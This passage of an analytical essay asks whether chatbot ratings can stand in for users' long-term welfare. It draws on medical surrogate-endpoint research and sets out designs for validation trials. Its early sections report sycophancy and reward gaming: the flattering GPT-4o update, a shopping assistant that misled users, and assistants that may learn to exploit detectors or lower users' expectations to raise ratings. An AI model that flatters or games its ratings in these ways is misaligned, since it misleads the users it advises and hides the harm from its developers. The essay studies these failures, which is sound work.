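Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over someone's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies did not clearly change the share of chosen replies that took over. The preference model therefore didn't reliably penalise such replies, but it didn't favour them as users seemed to, perhaps because its training covered more than users' approval. The prompts were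 artificial and the AI grader was inconsistent, so the evidence for both findings is modest.

Another possible explanation for the thumbs-up, according to Sharma and colleagues, is that people have a robust desire to defer. They don't regard deferring as a harm in itself. Someone worn out by a divorce may sensibly want help deciding what to write to her lawyer, and may still be glad of it a year later. If so, some of the flagged conversations gave people what they wanted on reflection. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish those users from the ones who would have regretted deferring.

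### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of this problem in a released product is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, changed its instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

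OpenAI had tested each change in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the worked example's terms, the new signal gave appeal more weight in the total. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but users' feedback can also favour agreeable answers.

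In its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

The A/B test that supported the update was unlikely to catch the fault, because it relied on much the same kind of feedback as the training. If a system has learned to get thumbs-up by flattering users, a test that counts thumbs-up will show an improvement. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time. The company has since promised to add one, and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results look good.

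The ratings may not have been the main cause, but the case shows that quick approval can conflict with the developer's considered judgement.

### Repairs and what they assume

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Delayed ratings let people judge advice by its results, and BITE has shown that software can collect second ratings in daily life. But delayed ratings help only if people discover what went wrong and connect it with the advice. Many probably won't, judging by the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and still approved. An assistant trained on delayed ratings could also learn to raise them by lowering users' expectations.

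Simulated hindsight is much faster, but it depends on how well the simulator predicts the way lives like the rater's tend to go. Such predictions are feasible for choosing a dishwasher, but for choosing a career, somebody would first have to collect the real outcomes and check the simulation against them.

Developers can avoid relying on what raters happen to like by writing down how an assistant should behave and having people or AI models judge its answers by those rules. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because the bias they study comes from the raters' preferences. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that training on the question "which response is better?" will produce sycophancy however much data developers collect, and that rules about what not to do are better than preferences. The claim about sycophancy seems too strong, because the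 reward models Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correction on most questions.

Using written principles relies on their writers knowing what serves people and on whoever applies them recognizing when an answer breaks them. OpenAI's written specification already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. No general rule could settle whether this particular woman should resign. An AI judge may also lack the facts it needs. A large language model played the simulated customers who were pleased with the misleading shopping assistant, and it saw only the conversation and took the false claims at face value.

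A narrower fix is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that an assistant may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by endorsing a view by omission. It also requires someone to know that the belief is false. Much bad advice involves no false belief, so the penalty would not apply to it.

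Developers could instead reward the outcome itself, such as whether the woman is in work and out of debt a year later. Sharma and colleagues recommend research on training that takes long-term outcomes into account. This approach deals most directly with false hopes, because raising someone's hopes does not in itself improve their finances. It works only if the chosen outcome captures what matters, researchers can separate the effect of the advice from luck, and people agree to let a company follow their lives. An assistant rewarded for users' employment after a year might learn to tell everyone to stay in their jobs, including people whose jobs are making them ill, which would make employment a worse measure of users' welfare.

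The remaining option is to train less. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping early, and stopping when the true score peaked would have kept most of the benefit. But they could locate that peak only because they had the true score. A developer who wants to stop before ratings and welfare diverge needs some measure of users' welfare that is not used in training.

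## What would show that a rating can stand in for a later outcome?

Following users for a year is slow and expensive. Developers would rather use brief ratings, and could safely do so if ratings led them to the same decisions as the follow-up. Statisticians use the term "surrogate" for an early measure that replaces a later outcome. Doctors have long relied on surrogates, such as blood pressure in place of strokes and deaths, and most of the tests of whether a surrogate is adequate come from medicine.

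Predictive validity, meaning that people who give higher ratings tend to fare better later, is better evidence than agreement among raters, which is a common defence of ratings. Raters can agree about something that has nothing to do with welfare. But even when ratings predict how each user will fare, the system with the higher ratings can be the one that leaves users worse off.

### How noise hides a real connection

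Agreement is still worth having, because a very noisy rating can't predict anything well. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error, from 0 to 1. Low reliability shrinks the correlation that researchers see:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of rating × reliability of outcome)

Suppose ratings and later welfare truly correlate at 0.5, the ratings have a reliability of 0.4, and the welfare questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. Measurement error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of 0.4 × 0.8, or about 0.57, so researchers would see a correlation of about 0.28. They might report that ratings account for 8% of the variation in welfare, when the true figure is 25%.

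These reliabilities are realistic. In the experiment where people read or listened to chatbot answers, single readers had a reliability of 0.24 and a panel of nine had 0.74. With the same questionnaire, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.22 for a single reader and 0.38 for the panel.

A weak correlation in a validation study may mean that the ratings are noisy rather than irrelevant. Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, but this assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. If some people give high marks to everything, including chatbots and their own lives, the correlation will look stronger than it should.

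### A higher rating and a worse outcome

Even ratings that clearly predict later welfare can mislead. Suppose a developer follows the users of two systems, and each system has two groups of users of equal size. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and later welfare is scored from 0 to 100.

| | Half the users | The other half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A: rating | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| System A: later welfare | 60 | 40 | 50 |
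| System B: rating | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| System B: later welfare | 55 | 35 | 45 |

Within each system, ratings correlate perfectly with how well people do later, and the correlation is still 0.76 when everyone is pooled. Yet B has the higher average rating and leaves its users five points worse off.

These numbers could arise if B were a more flattering version of A. Everyone would rate B one point higher than they would have rated A, but end up five points worse off. People with good prospects would still give higher ratings than people with poor ones, so ratings would predict who will do well, but we couldn't use them to tell how the change of system affected people.

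*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. So even if higher ratings cause better outcomes, a change that raises ratings could still make outcomes worse.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together do rule it out. Applied to A and B, they require that:

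- under each system, higher ratings go with better outcomes
- whatever rating we pick, at least as large a share of B's users as of A's rate their system above it
- among people who give the same rating, B's users fare at least as well as A's.

The example fails the last condition. People who rate A at 4 score 60. A rating of 4 for B falls halfway between B's two groups, so someone who gave it would score about 45. A developer can check this condition only by measuring later welfare under both systems, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

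A surrogate that is right on average can also hide harm to some people. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) mentions research that bounds how many people this could affect.

### Prentice's criteria

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known test of a surrogate. Two treatments should differ in their effect on the surrogate if and only if they differ in their effect on the true outcome.

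He turned this into two main requirements. The surrogate must help to predict the outcome, and the treatment must have no further effect on the outcome once we know the surrogate. For two chatbots, the second requirement is:

P(later outcome | rating, system) = P(later outcome | rating)

If two people both rated their advice a 4, learning which system each used should not change our forecast of how they will be doing in a year. In the example above, it would change the forecast by 15 points.

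A persuasive system violates this requirement because it affects people's lives in ways that the rating doesn't capture. Suppose two women in the same position ask whether to resign, and both rate the advice they get 4. One used a plain-spoken assistant and thought its advice fitted what she knew. The other used a persuasive assistant, which gave her false hopes of finding another job quickly. She is more likely to resign and to regret it, even though she gave the same rating as the first woman.

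In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, people's first ratings of the two assistants were almost identical, but one assistant left them much better off.

Prentice gives a parallel from cancer trials. Tumour shrinkage is an unreliable surrogate for survival if one drug is so toxic that it kills some patients regardless of its effect on the tumour. Two patients whose tumours have shrunk equally then have different chances of survival, depending on which drug they took.

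The requirement can fail even without such a bypass. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that something unmeasured may affect both the early measure and the later outcome. Suppose optimists rate every answer a point higher than pessimists and also score ten points higher on later welfare, because they keep applying for jobs. If a friendlier tone then raises everyone's rating by a point and changes nothing else, a prediction based on the old data would be a ten-point gain in later welfare, but welfare would stay the same.

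When researchers have ratings and outcomes for both systems, they can test the requirement by predicting the outcome from the rating and checking whether knowing which system was used improves the prediction. If it clearly does, the rating fails the requirement. A result showing no clear improvement doesn't establish that the rating meets it, because the study may have been too small to detect one.

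*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's main requirement, that a surrogate capture the whole effect of a treatment, a very high and probably unrealistic standard, since few surrogates meet it. The criticism seems fair, because a developer who only needs to know which system is better could accept a rating that misses part of the difference, provided the missing part is too small to reverse the ranking.

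### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of death from heart complications. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed these irregularities effectively. The US drug regulator approved the drugs for people with severe irregularities, and more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although no trial had checked whether they prevented deaths.

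Many doctors thought such a trial would be unethical because it seemed obvious that the drugs worked, according to an account by NIH, the US government's medical research agency. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) went ahead anyway. Researchers gave about 1,500 patients encainide, flecainide or a placebo, after confirming that a drug could suppress each patient's irregular heartbeats.

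After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated.

Doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats because these heartbeats predicted death. The drugs did suppress them, but also harmed patients in some other way. Fleming and DeMets conclude that correlation with an outcome is not enough to make a measure a surrogate for it. A company that releases a chatbot update because it earns more thumbs-up is reasoning the same way those doctors did, though few chatbot answers could do as much harm.

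A surrogate can also predict the outcome well for one treatment and poorly for another. Fleming and DeMets describe an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by 10% on average. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. A later drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Similarly, ratings might be a good guide to which of two systems explains things more clearly but a bad guide to which should offer more reassurance.

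Some surrogate outcomes matter in themselves. Milrinone, a drug for heart failure, let patients exercise more, which they presumably valued, but 29% of those who took it died, compared with 23% on placebo. Similarly, a developer who knows only that a kind answer comforts people can't judge whether the comfort is worth any later harm.

### Predicting the outcome from several early measures

A developer can combine ratings with other early measures. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine several early measures into one prediction of the later outcome. The method needs two datasets. The first contains people's early measures and later outcomes, but need not record who received which treatment. The second comes from an experiment that compares treatments but has only the early measures so far.

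Researchers use the first dataset to work out how the early measures predict the outcome. They then apply that prediction, the surrogate index, to everyone in the experiment and compare the averages:

estimated effect = average prediction with the new system − average prediction with the old one

Suppose that, in the records of past users, each extra rating point goes with 2 more points of welfare after a year, and improvement in the original problem within a month goes with 10 more. A new system raises the average rating by 1 point but lowers the share of people whose problem improves from 60% to 30%. Its estimated effect on welfare after a year is 2 × 1 + 10 × (−0.3) = −1 point, although someone comparing only the ratings would have chosen the new system.

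Athey and colleagues tested the method on a programme that helped Californians on public assistance find work in the 1980s. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues tried to estimate this increase from the early records, without using the nine-year result. They used data on 13,725 people at three other sites to learn how early records predict later employment.

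| Quarters of early records used | Estimate if the early effect simply lasted | Estimate from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With a year and a half of records, the index's estimate was very close to the nine-year result. Assuming that the early effect would last gave almost double the true figure, because the programme's benefits faded.

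This is encouraging for measures collected over 18 months, but it doesn't show that a half-minute rating is enough. The early measures were employment, earnings and benefit payments, which closely resembled the outcome, and the first six quarters of employment were part of it. Even so, the index was far too low when it used only one quarter of records. One quarter's employment resembles nine years of employment much more closely than a click on answer A resembles a year of the woman's life.

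### Would the assumptions hold for chatbots?

The method rests on three assumptions, which differ greatly in how plausible they are for chatbot ratings.

Unconfoundedness means that the people who received each treatment were comparable to begin with, apart from differences that the researchers measured and adjusted for. A company can ensure this by assigning users to systems at random, but the comparison can still be skewed if only some users leave ratings. For example, if one system annoys people so much that they close the window without rating it, the people who do rate it are no longer comparable with those who rate the other system.

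Surrogacy applies Prentice's main requirement to all the early measures together. It is hard to believe that a brief rating alone meets it, because a persuasive system can change what people do without changing how they rate it. Adding other measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict sales. This works for informative adverts but fails for clickbait, which attracts people with no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the website reduces the error, since people who were tricked into clicking soon leave. In the woman's case, a developer could add what she believes about her chances of finding work, whether she resigned, and whether she has had any interviews a month later.

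Athey and colleagues prove that researchers can't test the three assumptions with the data in this set-up. They also prove that if surrogacy fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the early measures are consistent with an effect of any size in either direction. To narrow that range, researchers need a limit on how much the treatment could affect the outcome other than through the early measures, and they can't get that limit from these data.

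Comparability means that the early measures predict the outcome equally well, and in the same way, in both datasets. Suppose a developer learns what a rating of 4 predicts from people who used a blunt assistant, then applies this to an assistant that flatters. A 4 for the flattering assistant may go with much worse outcomes. The two groups don't have to be alike in every way, though. People in Riverside differed substantially from those at the other sites in ethnicity and earlier employment, but the index still worked well.

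Online companies have often tried predictions like these, though seldom with welfare as the outcome. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that a change that looks good in a short experiment seldom turns out bad in the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of whatever the company wants to predict.

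Evidence from Netflix partly supports surrogate indexes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index's predictions with results after two months, and the two agreed on statistical significance in about 95% of cases. But about 79% of the two-month results showed no significant effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have matched about 79% of them. Of the changes the index would have approved, 79% also passed after two months, and the index missed 35% of the changes that passed at two months.

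The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list are more worrying for chatbots. Facebook removed some of the quality checks from a random group of users' feeds. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Removing the checks on clickbait and pages full of adverts had the biggest effects. When Facebook cut back to sending only relevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. In both cases, the version that did better at first offered more of what catches people's attention and less of what they find worthwhile. Flattery from a chatbot could have a similar effect.

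Sigerson and colleagues say that chatbot developers may face a similar problem. The developers' problem is probably harder, because the platforms were mostly predicting later use from earlier use. An early measure could predict very well whether the woman will keep using her assistant but poorly predict whether its advice helped her.

### Many comparisons, not just many users

A more direct test checks whether differences in ratings have predicted differences in outcomes across many past experiments. Medical statisticians call this trial-level surrogacy. Each randomised comparison of two systems is one point on a graph, with the difference in average rating on the horizontal axis and the difference in how well users fared on the vertical axis. If the points lie close to a rising line, a developer can use the line to predict the outcome of the next comparison from its ratings.

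*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* treats this as separate from whether patients with better early results live longer, and the two questions can have different answers. Systems A and B would give only one data point, a rating difference of +1 and a welfare difference of −5, even though ratings predict welfare perfectly among the users of each system. Conversely, individual ratings may be nearly useless for predicting welfare while averages over thousands of people rank systems correctly.

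Testing whether a rating can stand in for later welfare requires many systems, because adding users makes each comparison between systems more precise but doesn't add comparisons. Two systems give only one comparison, which can't show how differences in ratings relate to differences in welfare. Suppose a developer has five independent comparisons and finds a correlation of 0.8 between the two. The uncertainty range runs from −0.28 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be almost perfect or slightly negative. With 30 comparisons and the same correlation, the range narrows to between 0.62 and 0.90.

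Researchers with too few trials for this kind of analysis sometimes divide large trials into smaller units. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, cites a minimum of ten trials. It had only two, so it grouped their hospitals by region into 28 units with a median of 170 patients. A chatbot developer could divide users by country or type of problem. That would show whether ratings are a better guide for some users than for others, but the data would still come from the same few systems and couldn't show how a very different system would behave.

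Chance can also make ratings seem to predict later welfare. If a company compares two identical systems and one group happens to contain more contented people, that group will give higher ratings and later report higher welfare. When the differences in ratings and welfare from many such comparisons are plotted against each other, the points will form a rising line even though no system had any effect. Sigerson and colleagues explain that companies can see the problem by reshuffling users into fake treatment groups and finding the same line. Larger experiments reduce the problem. So does randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then measuring the difference in ratings in one half and the difference in outcomes in the other, so that the same chance difference between groups can't affect both.

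Long-running experiments are also an unrepresentative sample, because companies usually stop tests of obviously bad changes early. As a result, companies learn much less about whether ratings predict serious harm than about whether ratings predict modest improvements.

Even in medicine, researchers often claim more than they have shown. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviewed studies of whether the time patients live without their cancer getting worse can stand in for how long they live. In 47 studies, the researchers concluded that it could. Only 24 of these reported that differences on the early measure accounted for at least 60% of the variation across trials in survival differences, and 15 gave no quantitative argument at all.

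### Why a validated rating doesn't stay validated

If a developer does all this and finds that ratings predicted outcomes well across 30 comparisons, the finding applies only to the kinds of systems compared. Prentice stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a valid surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. The experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues similarly agreed that a surrogate learned from experiments with notifications could be very misleading in experiments with ranking.

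If the 30 comparisons were between assistants whose answers differed in length and layout, the result may well hold for another change of layout. There is little reason to expect it to hold for an assistant that remembers past conversations or argues more persuasively, because these features affect people's lives in new ways.

Users also change. Arena's voters became harder to please over time even when the models stayed the same, so a given rating may not mean what it meant two years earlier. According to Sigerson and colleagues, short experiments include too many heavy users and can miss people who visit rarely. If a product spreads from enthusiasts to people who take its advice more literally, the same rating could be followed by different outcomes.

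Training on the rating is the most serious change because it tends to make the rating a worse guide to the later outcome. One of the experts gave an example from online platforms. A company finds that people who are active seven days after a change tend to be active at 60 days, so it starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day seven goes up, but the reason it used to predict activity on day 60 no longer holds.

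Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a library of surrogate indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. A library for chatbots would need to record which models, users and training methods each index covered. A developer who changed any of these should run at least one new long-term experiment before relying on the index again. That experiment should test a change that could plausibly raise ratings while making people worse off.

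## How could a validation study for a decision-support system be run?

The woman with the difficult manager can resign now or stay while she looks for another job. Her click compared two pieces of advice, but a follow-up can show only how the year went after the choice she made, so no study can check whether her own preference was right.

Researchers can check whether preferences like hers are right on average, but they have to give some people, chosen at random, the answer they liked less. If the study only followed people who acted on the answer they chose, it would include nobody who got the answer they turned down. Comparing people who chose A with people who chose B wouldn't work either, because those drawn to "resign now" may have worse jobs or richer partners.

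### Letting chance pick the advice

For job advice, researchers would recruit people who are seriously considering leaving a job but haven't decided. Before getting any advice, each person would report their income, savings, mood and satisfaction with life, and say what they would count as a bad result. They would then ask the assistant about their situation and see two answers, each from a different system. They would mark the better answer or say they have no preference.

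A computer then picks one of the two answers at random, with equal chances, regardless of which one the person clicked. The other answer disappears, and the conversation continues from the one that was picked. Over the next month the person can come back with more questions or ask for help with a CV or a resignation letter, but they are free to ignore all of it.

After two weeks, the researchers ask what the person remembers of the advice and what they have done about it. After three months they ask about work, money and sleep. After a year they repeat those questions, and ask how satisfied the person is with life and whether things went well by the standards they set at the start. The one-year results decide the matter, and the earlier ones help to explain them. The estimate is a simple difference:

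benefit of the preferred answer = mean outcome of people who got the answer they preferred − mean outcome of people who got the other one

Because the computer assigned answers without using the clicks, and each answer had an equal chance, both groups should contain the same mix of people. If the computer had given answer A to 70% of people, those who like A would be over-represented in the first group, and they may differ from those who like B in savings and many other ways.

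Medical researchers already run trials in which they record every patient's preference and then randomise everyone regardless. Walter, Blaha and Esserman (2023), in *Taking a chance*, call this the fully randomised preference design. *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* (2008) identified 17 such trials.

### Reading the result

Here is an invented set of results for 1,000 people, with outcomes scored from 0 to 100. A stands for one system's answers and B for the other's.

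| | Mean outcome with A | Mean outcome with B |
|---|---|---|
| 600 people who preferred A | 54 | 56 |
| 400 people who preferred B | 50 | 58 |

People who got the answer they preferred average 0.6 × 54 + 0.4 × 58 = 55.6. The others average 0.6 × 56 + 0.4 × 50 = 53.6. The estimate is therefore +2, so people did better on average with the advice they preferred.

Yet B was better for both groups, and a developer who counted votes would have picked A by 60 to 40. Giving everyone B would have produced an average of 56.8, higher than giving each person the one they preferred. So a positive estimate can support the claim that ratings are informative about single answers, even when the ratings rank the two systems wrongly. Researchers should report all four averages as well as the estimate.

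A positive estimate also doesn't show how many people chose well. An average gain of 2 points could mean that everyone gained 2, or that 60% gained 10 and 40% lost 10.

The meaning of an estimate of zero depends on its uncertainty range. A range from −1 to +1 would mean ratings barely predict which advice will help, while −10 to +10 would mean the study was too small to tell. The estimate could also be zero because most pairs of answers recommended the same thing in different words. Researchers should therefore include many pairs that recommend different actions, and analyse them separately.

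If the estimate is clearly negative, people tend to do worse with the advice they like, and training on their ratings would probably make the assistant's advice worse. That wouldn't justify training on the reverse of the ratings, because an assistant can get low ratings in many ways that don't help anyone.

### Problems with the design

Everyone in this study has read both answers. If the computer gives the woman answer A, she still knows B's advice about finding another job first, and may act on it. This would make the two groups more alike than if each person had seen only one answer, so the study would probably understate any difference between the answers.

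Disappointment can make ratings seem to predict welfare better than they do. Walter, Blaha and Esserman warn that patients who don't get their preferred treatment may feel "reluctant acquiescence" and resentment, and do worse as a result. Similarly, if the woman clicks on B and the conversation continues from A, she may put less effort into it. People who got their preferred answer would then do better even if it was no wiser than the other. Shi and colleagues found that people who had wanted a chatbot liked it more, which suggests that this could happen with AI too.

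The medical evidence on whether patients do better when they get the treatment they prefer is mixed. *Association of Patient Treatment Preference With Dropout and Clinical Outcomes* (2020) pooled trials of psychological therapies. According to NEJM Journal Watch, patients who got their preferred therapy were 38% less likely to drop out and had a better relationship with their therapist, but their depression did not improve more. *The impact of patient choice on uptake adherence and outcomes* mentions another review, of 53 studies, in which outcomes were 0.28 standard deviations better for patients who got their preference. In a validation study, even an effect a fifth that size could be mistaken for evidence that ratings track welfare.

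Researchers can reduce the problem by telling everyone at the start that the answer will be chosen at random, and by asking for the comparison as feedback instead of offering it as a choice. They can also give most weight to outcomes such as debt, because disappointment affects these less than it affects a satisfaction score.

Many people won't follow the advice they get, but the main analysis should still keep everyone in the group the computer assigned them to. People who act on "resign now" differ from people who act on "find another job first", so leaving out those who don't follow their advice would undo the randomisation. Keeping them in also suits the purpose of the study, because advice that people ignore does them little good.

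But it makes the effect harder to detect. If getting A instead of B changes what one person in ten does, and the change is worth half a standard deviation to that person, the average difference is only 0.05 standard deviations.

### A coin toss for major decisions

The closest precedent shows how hard it is to influence major decisions. *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a virtual coin. The study began in January 2013 and collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, including 2,186 on whether to quit a job. For most questions, heads meant making a change and tails meant not making one. Levitt surveyed people two and six months later.

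Some people followed the coin toss. For important decisions, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship, people who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely to make the change than those who got tails. For quitting a job, the difference was only 6 points after two months and 7 points after six months.

Levitt estimated how the change itself affected people by dividing one difference by another:

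effect of the change = (mean happiness after heads − mean happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

After six months, people who got heads on an important decision were about 0.24 points happier, on a ten-point scale, than those who got tails. They were also 11.2 percentage points more likely to have made the change. Dividing the first difference by the second gives an estimated benefit of about 2.2 points for people whose decision the coin swayed. After two months, the estimated benefit was 0.6 points and could easily have been due to chance, so a study that ended then would have missed it.

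The estimated benefit of quitting a job was 5.2 points after six months, with an uncertainty range of about 0.7 to 9.7. The range is wide because the coin toss changed the decisions of only about 7 people in 100, so the calculation multiplies any error in the happiness difference by about 14.

The division is valid only if the coin affected happiness solely through the decision. That is plausible for a coin but less so for advice, because a kind answer may comfort the woman even if she doesn't act on it.

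Levitt's participants were also unusual. Most heard about the study through media connected with his book *Freakonomics*, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. The results apply to people so undecided that a coin toss could sway them, and may not apply to someone with four months' savings. Still, Levitt suggests that people may be too cautious about major changes. If so, advice like A could be better for some undecided people than its critics assume, which is a good reason to measure outcomes instead of asking experts which answer is wiser.

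About 30% of participants named a friend or relative whom Levitt could also survey. Where both replied about an important decision after two months, participants said they had followed the coin 61% of the time, while their friends or relatives said 57%. People might similarly exaggerate how closely they followed an assistant's advice, so researchers should also ask someone who knows them. People who had followed the coin were also more likely to answer the survey, which Levitt estimates accounts for about a fifth of the coin's apparent effect on important decisions after two months and 25 to 30% after six months.

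### Other ways to run the trial

Researchers could have contractors compare the two answers. The person who asked would see only one of them, picked at random, so they couldn't be disappointed about missing the other or borrow ideas from it. The researchers would then check whether people did better with the answer the contractors preferred. This would test the contractors' ratings but not the ratings of the person who asked. A reward model could also score both answers, which would test the score that developers train on and add very little to the study's cost.

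A study could also randomly assign each person to use one assistant for several months. This design is closest to ordinary use and captures effects that build up over many conversations. It tests whether the assistant with higher ratings does its users more good, but provides little evidence about whether any single rating is right.

A third kind of trial randomises whether people get a choice at all. One group chooses between A and B, and the other gets one of them at random. Walter, Turner and colleagues (2017), in *Estimation of treatment preference effects in clinical trials*, show how such a trial can separate three effects. The invented results above illustrate them:

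- The treatment effect is the average difference between A and B for everyone, which is 52.4 − 56.8 = −4.4.
- The selection effect is the difference between people who prefer A and people who prefer B, averaged over the two answers. It is 55 − 54 = +1.
- The preference effect is half the difference between A's advantage among people who prefer A (−2) and its advantage among people who prefer B (−8). It is +3, so A did less harm to the people who preferred it.

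Such a trial is useful for deciding whether to let users choose, but it is an inefficient way to test ratings, because about half the people without a choice will get the answer they would have preferred anyway. In the example, people with a choice would average 55.6 and people without one would average 54.6. This 1-point difference is half the original 2 points, so detecting it would take four times as many people.

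In a medical trial that Walter, Turner and colleagues analyse, 69% of the patients who could choose had no preference. Researchers testing AI advice should therefore let people say they have no preference, since forcing them to choose would add random answers to the data.

Combining two of these designs is probably best. Half the participants would compare both answers themselves, while the other half would see one answer and leave the comparison to separate raters. If the halves gave very different estimates, researchers would investigate disappointment, the effect of reading both answers, and differences between users' and raters' preferences as possible causes.

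### How many people would it take?

Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when there is none (a 5% two-sided test).

With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two averages is √(2/n) standard deviations. A result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Because chance can make the observed difference smaller than the true one, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero to be detected 80% of the time. That makes 2.80 in total, so for a true difference of d standard deviations:

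n = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| True difference, in standard deviations | People per group | People per group if 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 8,970 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,240 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 560 |

If the standard deviation is 20 points, a study would need to recruit almost 18,000 people who are thinking of leaving their jobs to detect an average difference of one point. That is a large sample for a university, but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

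Adjusting for people's starting scores reduces the number of people needed, because some of the variation in later scores was already present at the start. If starting and later scores correlate at r, the study needs only 1 − r² times as many people. In the UK government's trial of AI advice, the correlation over a few weeks was at least 0.89, which would cut the number from 6,280 to about 1,300. The reduction is smaller over longer periods. Levitt's two happiness surveys, four months apart, correlated at 0.47, which would cut the number only to about 4,900.

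It is sensible to start with outcomes that can be measured soon, when they are what the person wanted. A student who asks how to revise for Friday's exam will have a mark soon afterwards, and a programmer can see within an hour whether a suggested fix works. The effects may also be larger, because other events have less time to intervene. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, researchers need fewer than 600 people per group, even with 30% dropout. A small study would also show how many people follow the advice and how many resent losing their preferred answer.

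If ratings can't identify the better advice for an exam later that week, there is little reason to trust them on career advice. Success with exam advice would be weaker evidence about careers than failure would, because students know a good deal about what has worked for them before, while few people have quit enough jobs to learn how quitting usually turns out.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Suppose a year-long study tests five outcomes on three dates, and ratings are unrelated to all of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is still about 54%. Researchers should therefore pre-register the study by publishing a plan before they collect data. The plan should state the main outcome and date, the smallest difference that would matter, and how the analysis will treat ties and missing answers.

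The plan should also name the few groups the researchers will compare. Ratings may be a good guide for people with plenty of savings and a bad one for people who could lose their homes. But detecting a difference in benefit between two halves of the sample takes four times as many people as detecting an overall benefit of the same size. For 0.05 standard deviations, that is about 25,000 per group. Most studies can detect only large differences of this kind, so failing to find one is weak evidence that ratings work equally well for everybody.

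### Keeping in touch

Dropout can create a difference where none exists. Suppose one group gets the answer they prefer and the other doesn't. In each group, 80% of people do well and score 60, while 20% do badly and score 30, so both groups average 54. If everyone in the first group replies, but half of those who did badly in the second group don't, the second group will appear to average 56.7. The apparent gap of 2.7 points is larger than the one-point effect the study was designed to find, and recruiting more people won't remove it.

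Levitt received 13,935 surveys after two months but only 8,159 after six, partly because the study ended before some people's second survey was due. Among participants who had named a friend, counting the friends' replies raised the share with at least one follow-up from 77% to 84%. Researchers can also pay people to reply, keep the last survey short and, with permission, check employment records. They should then report how the result would change if the people with no follow-up data had done unusually well or badly.

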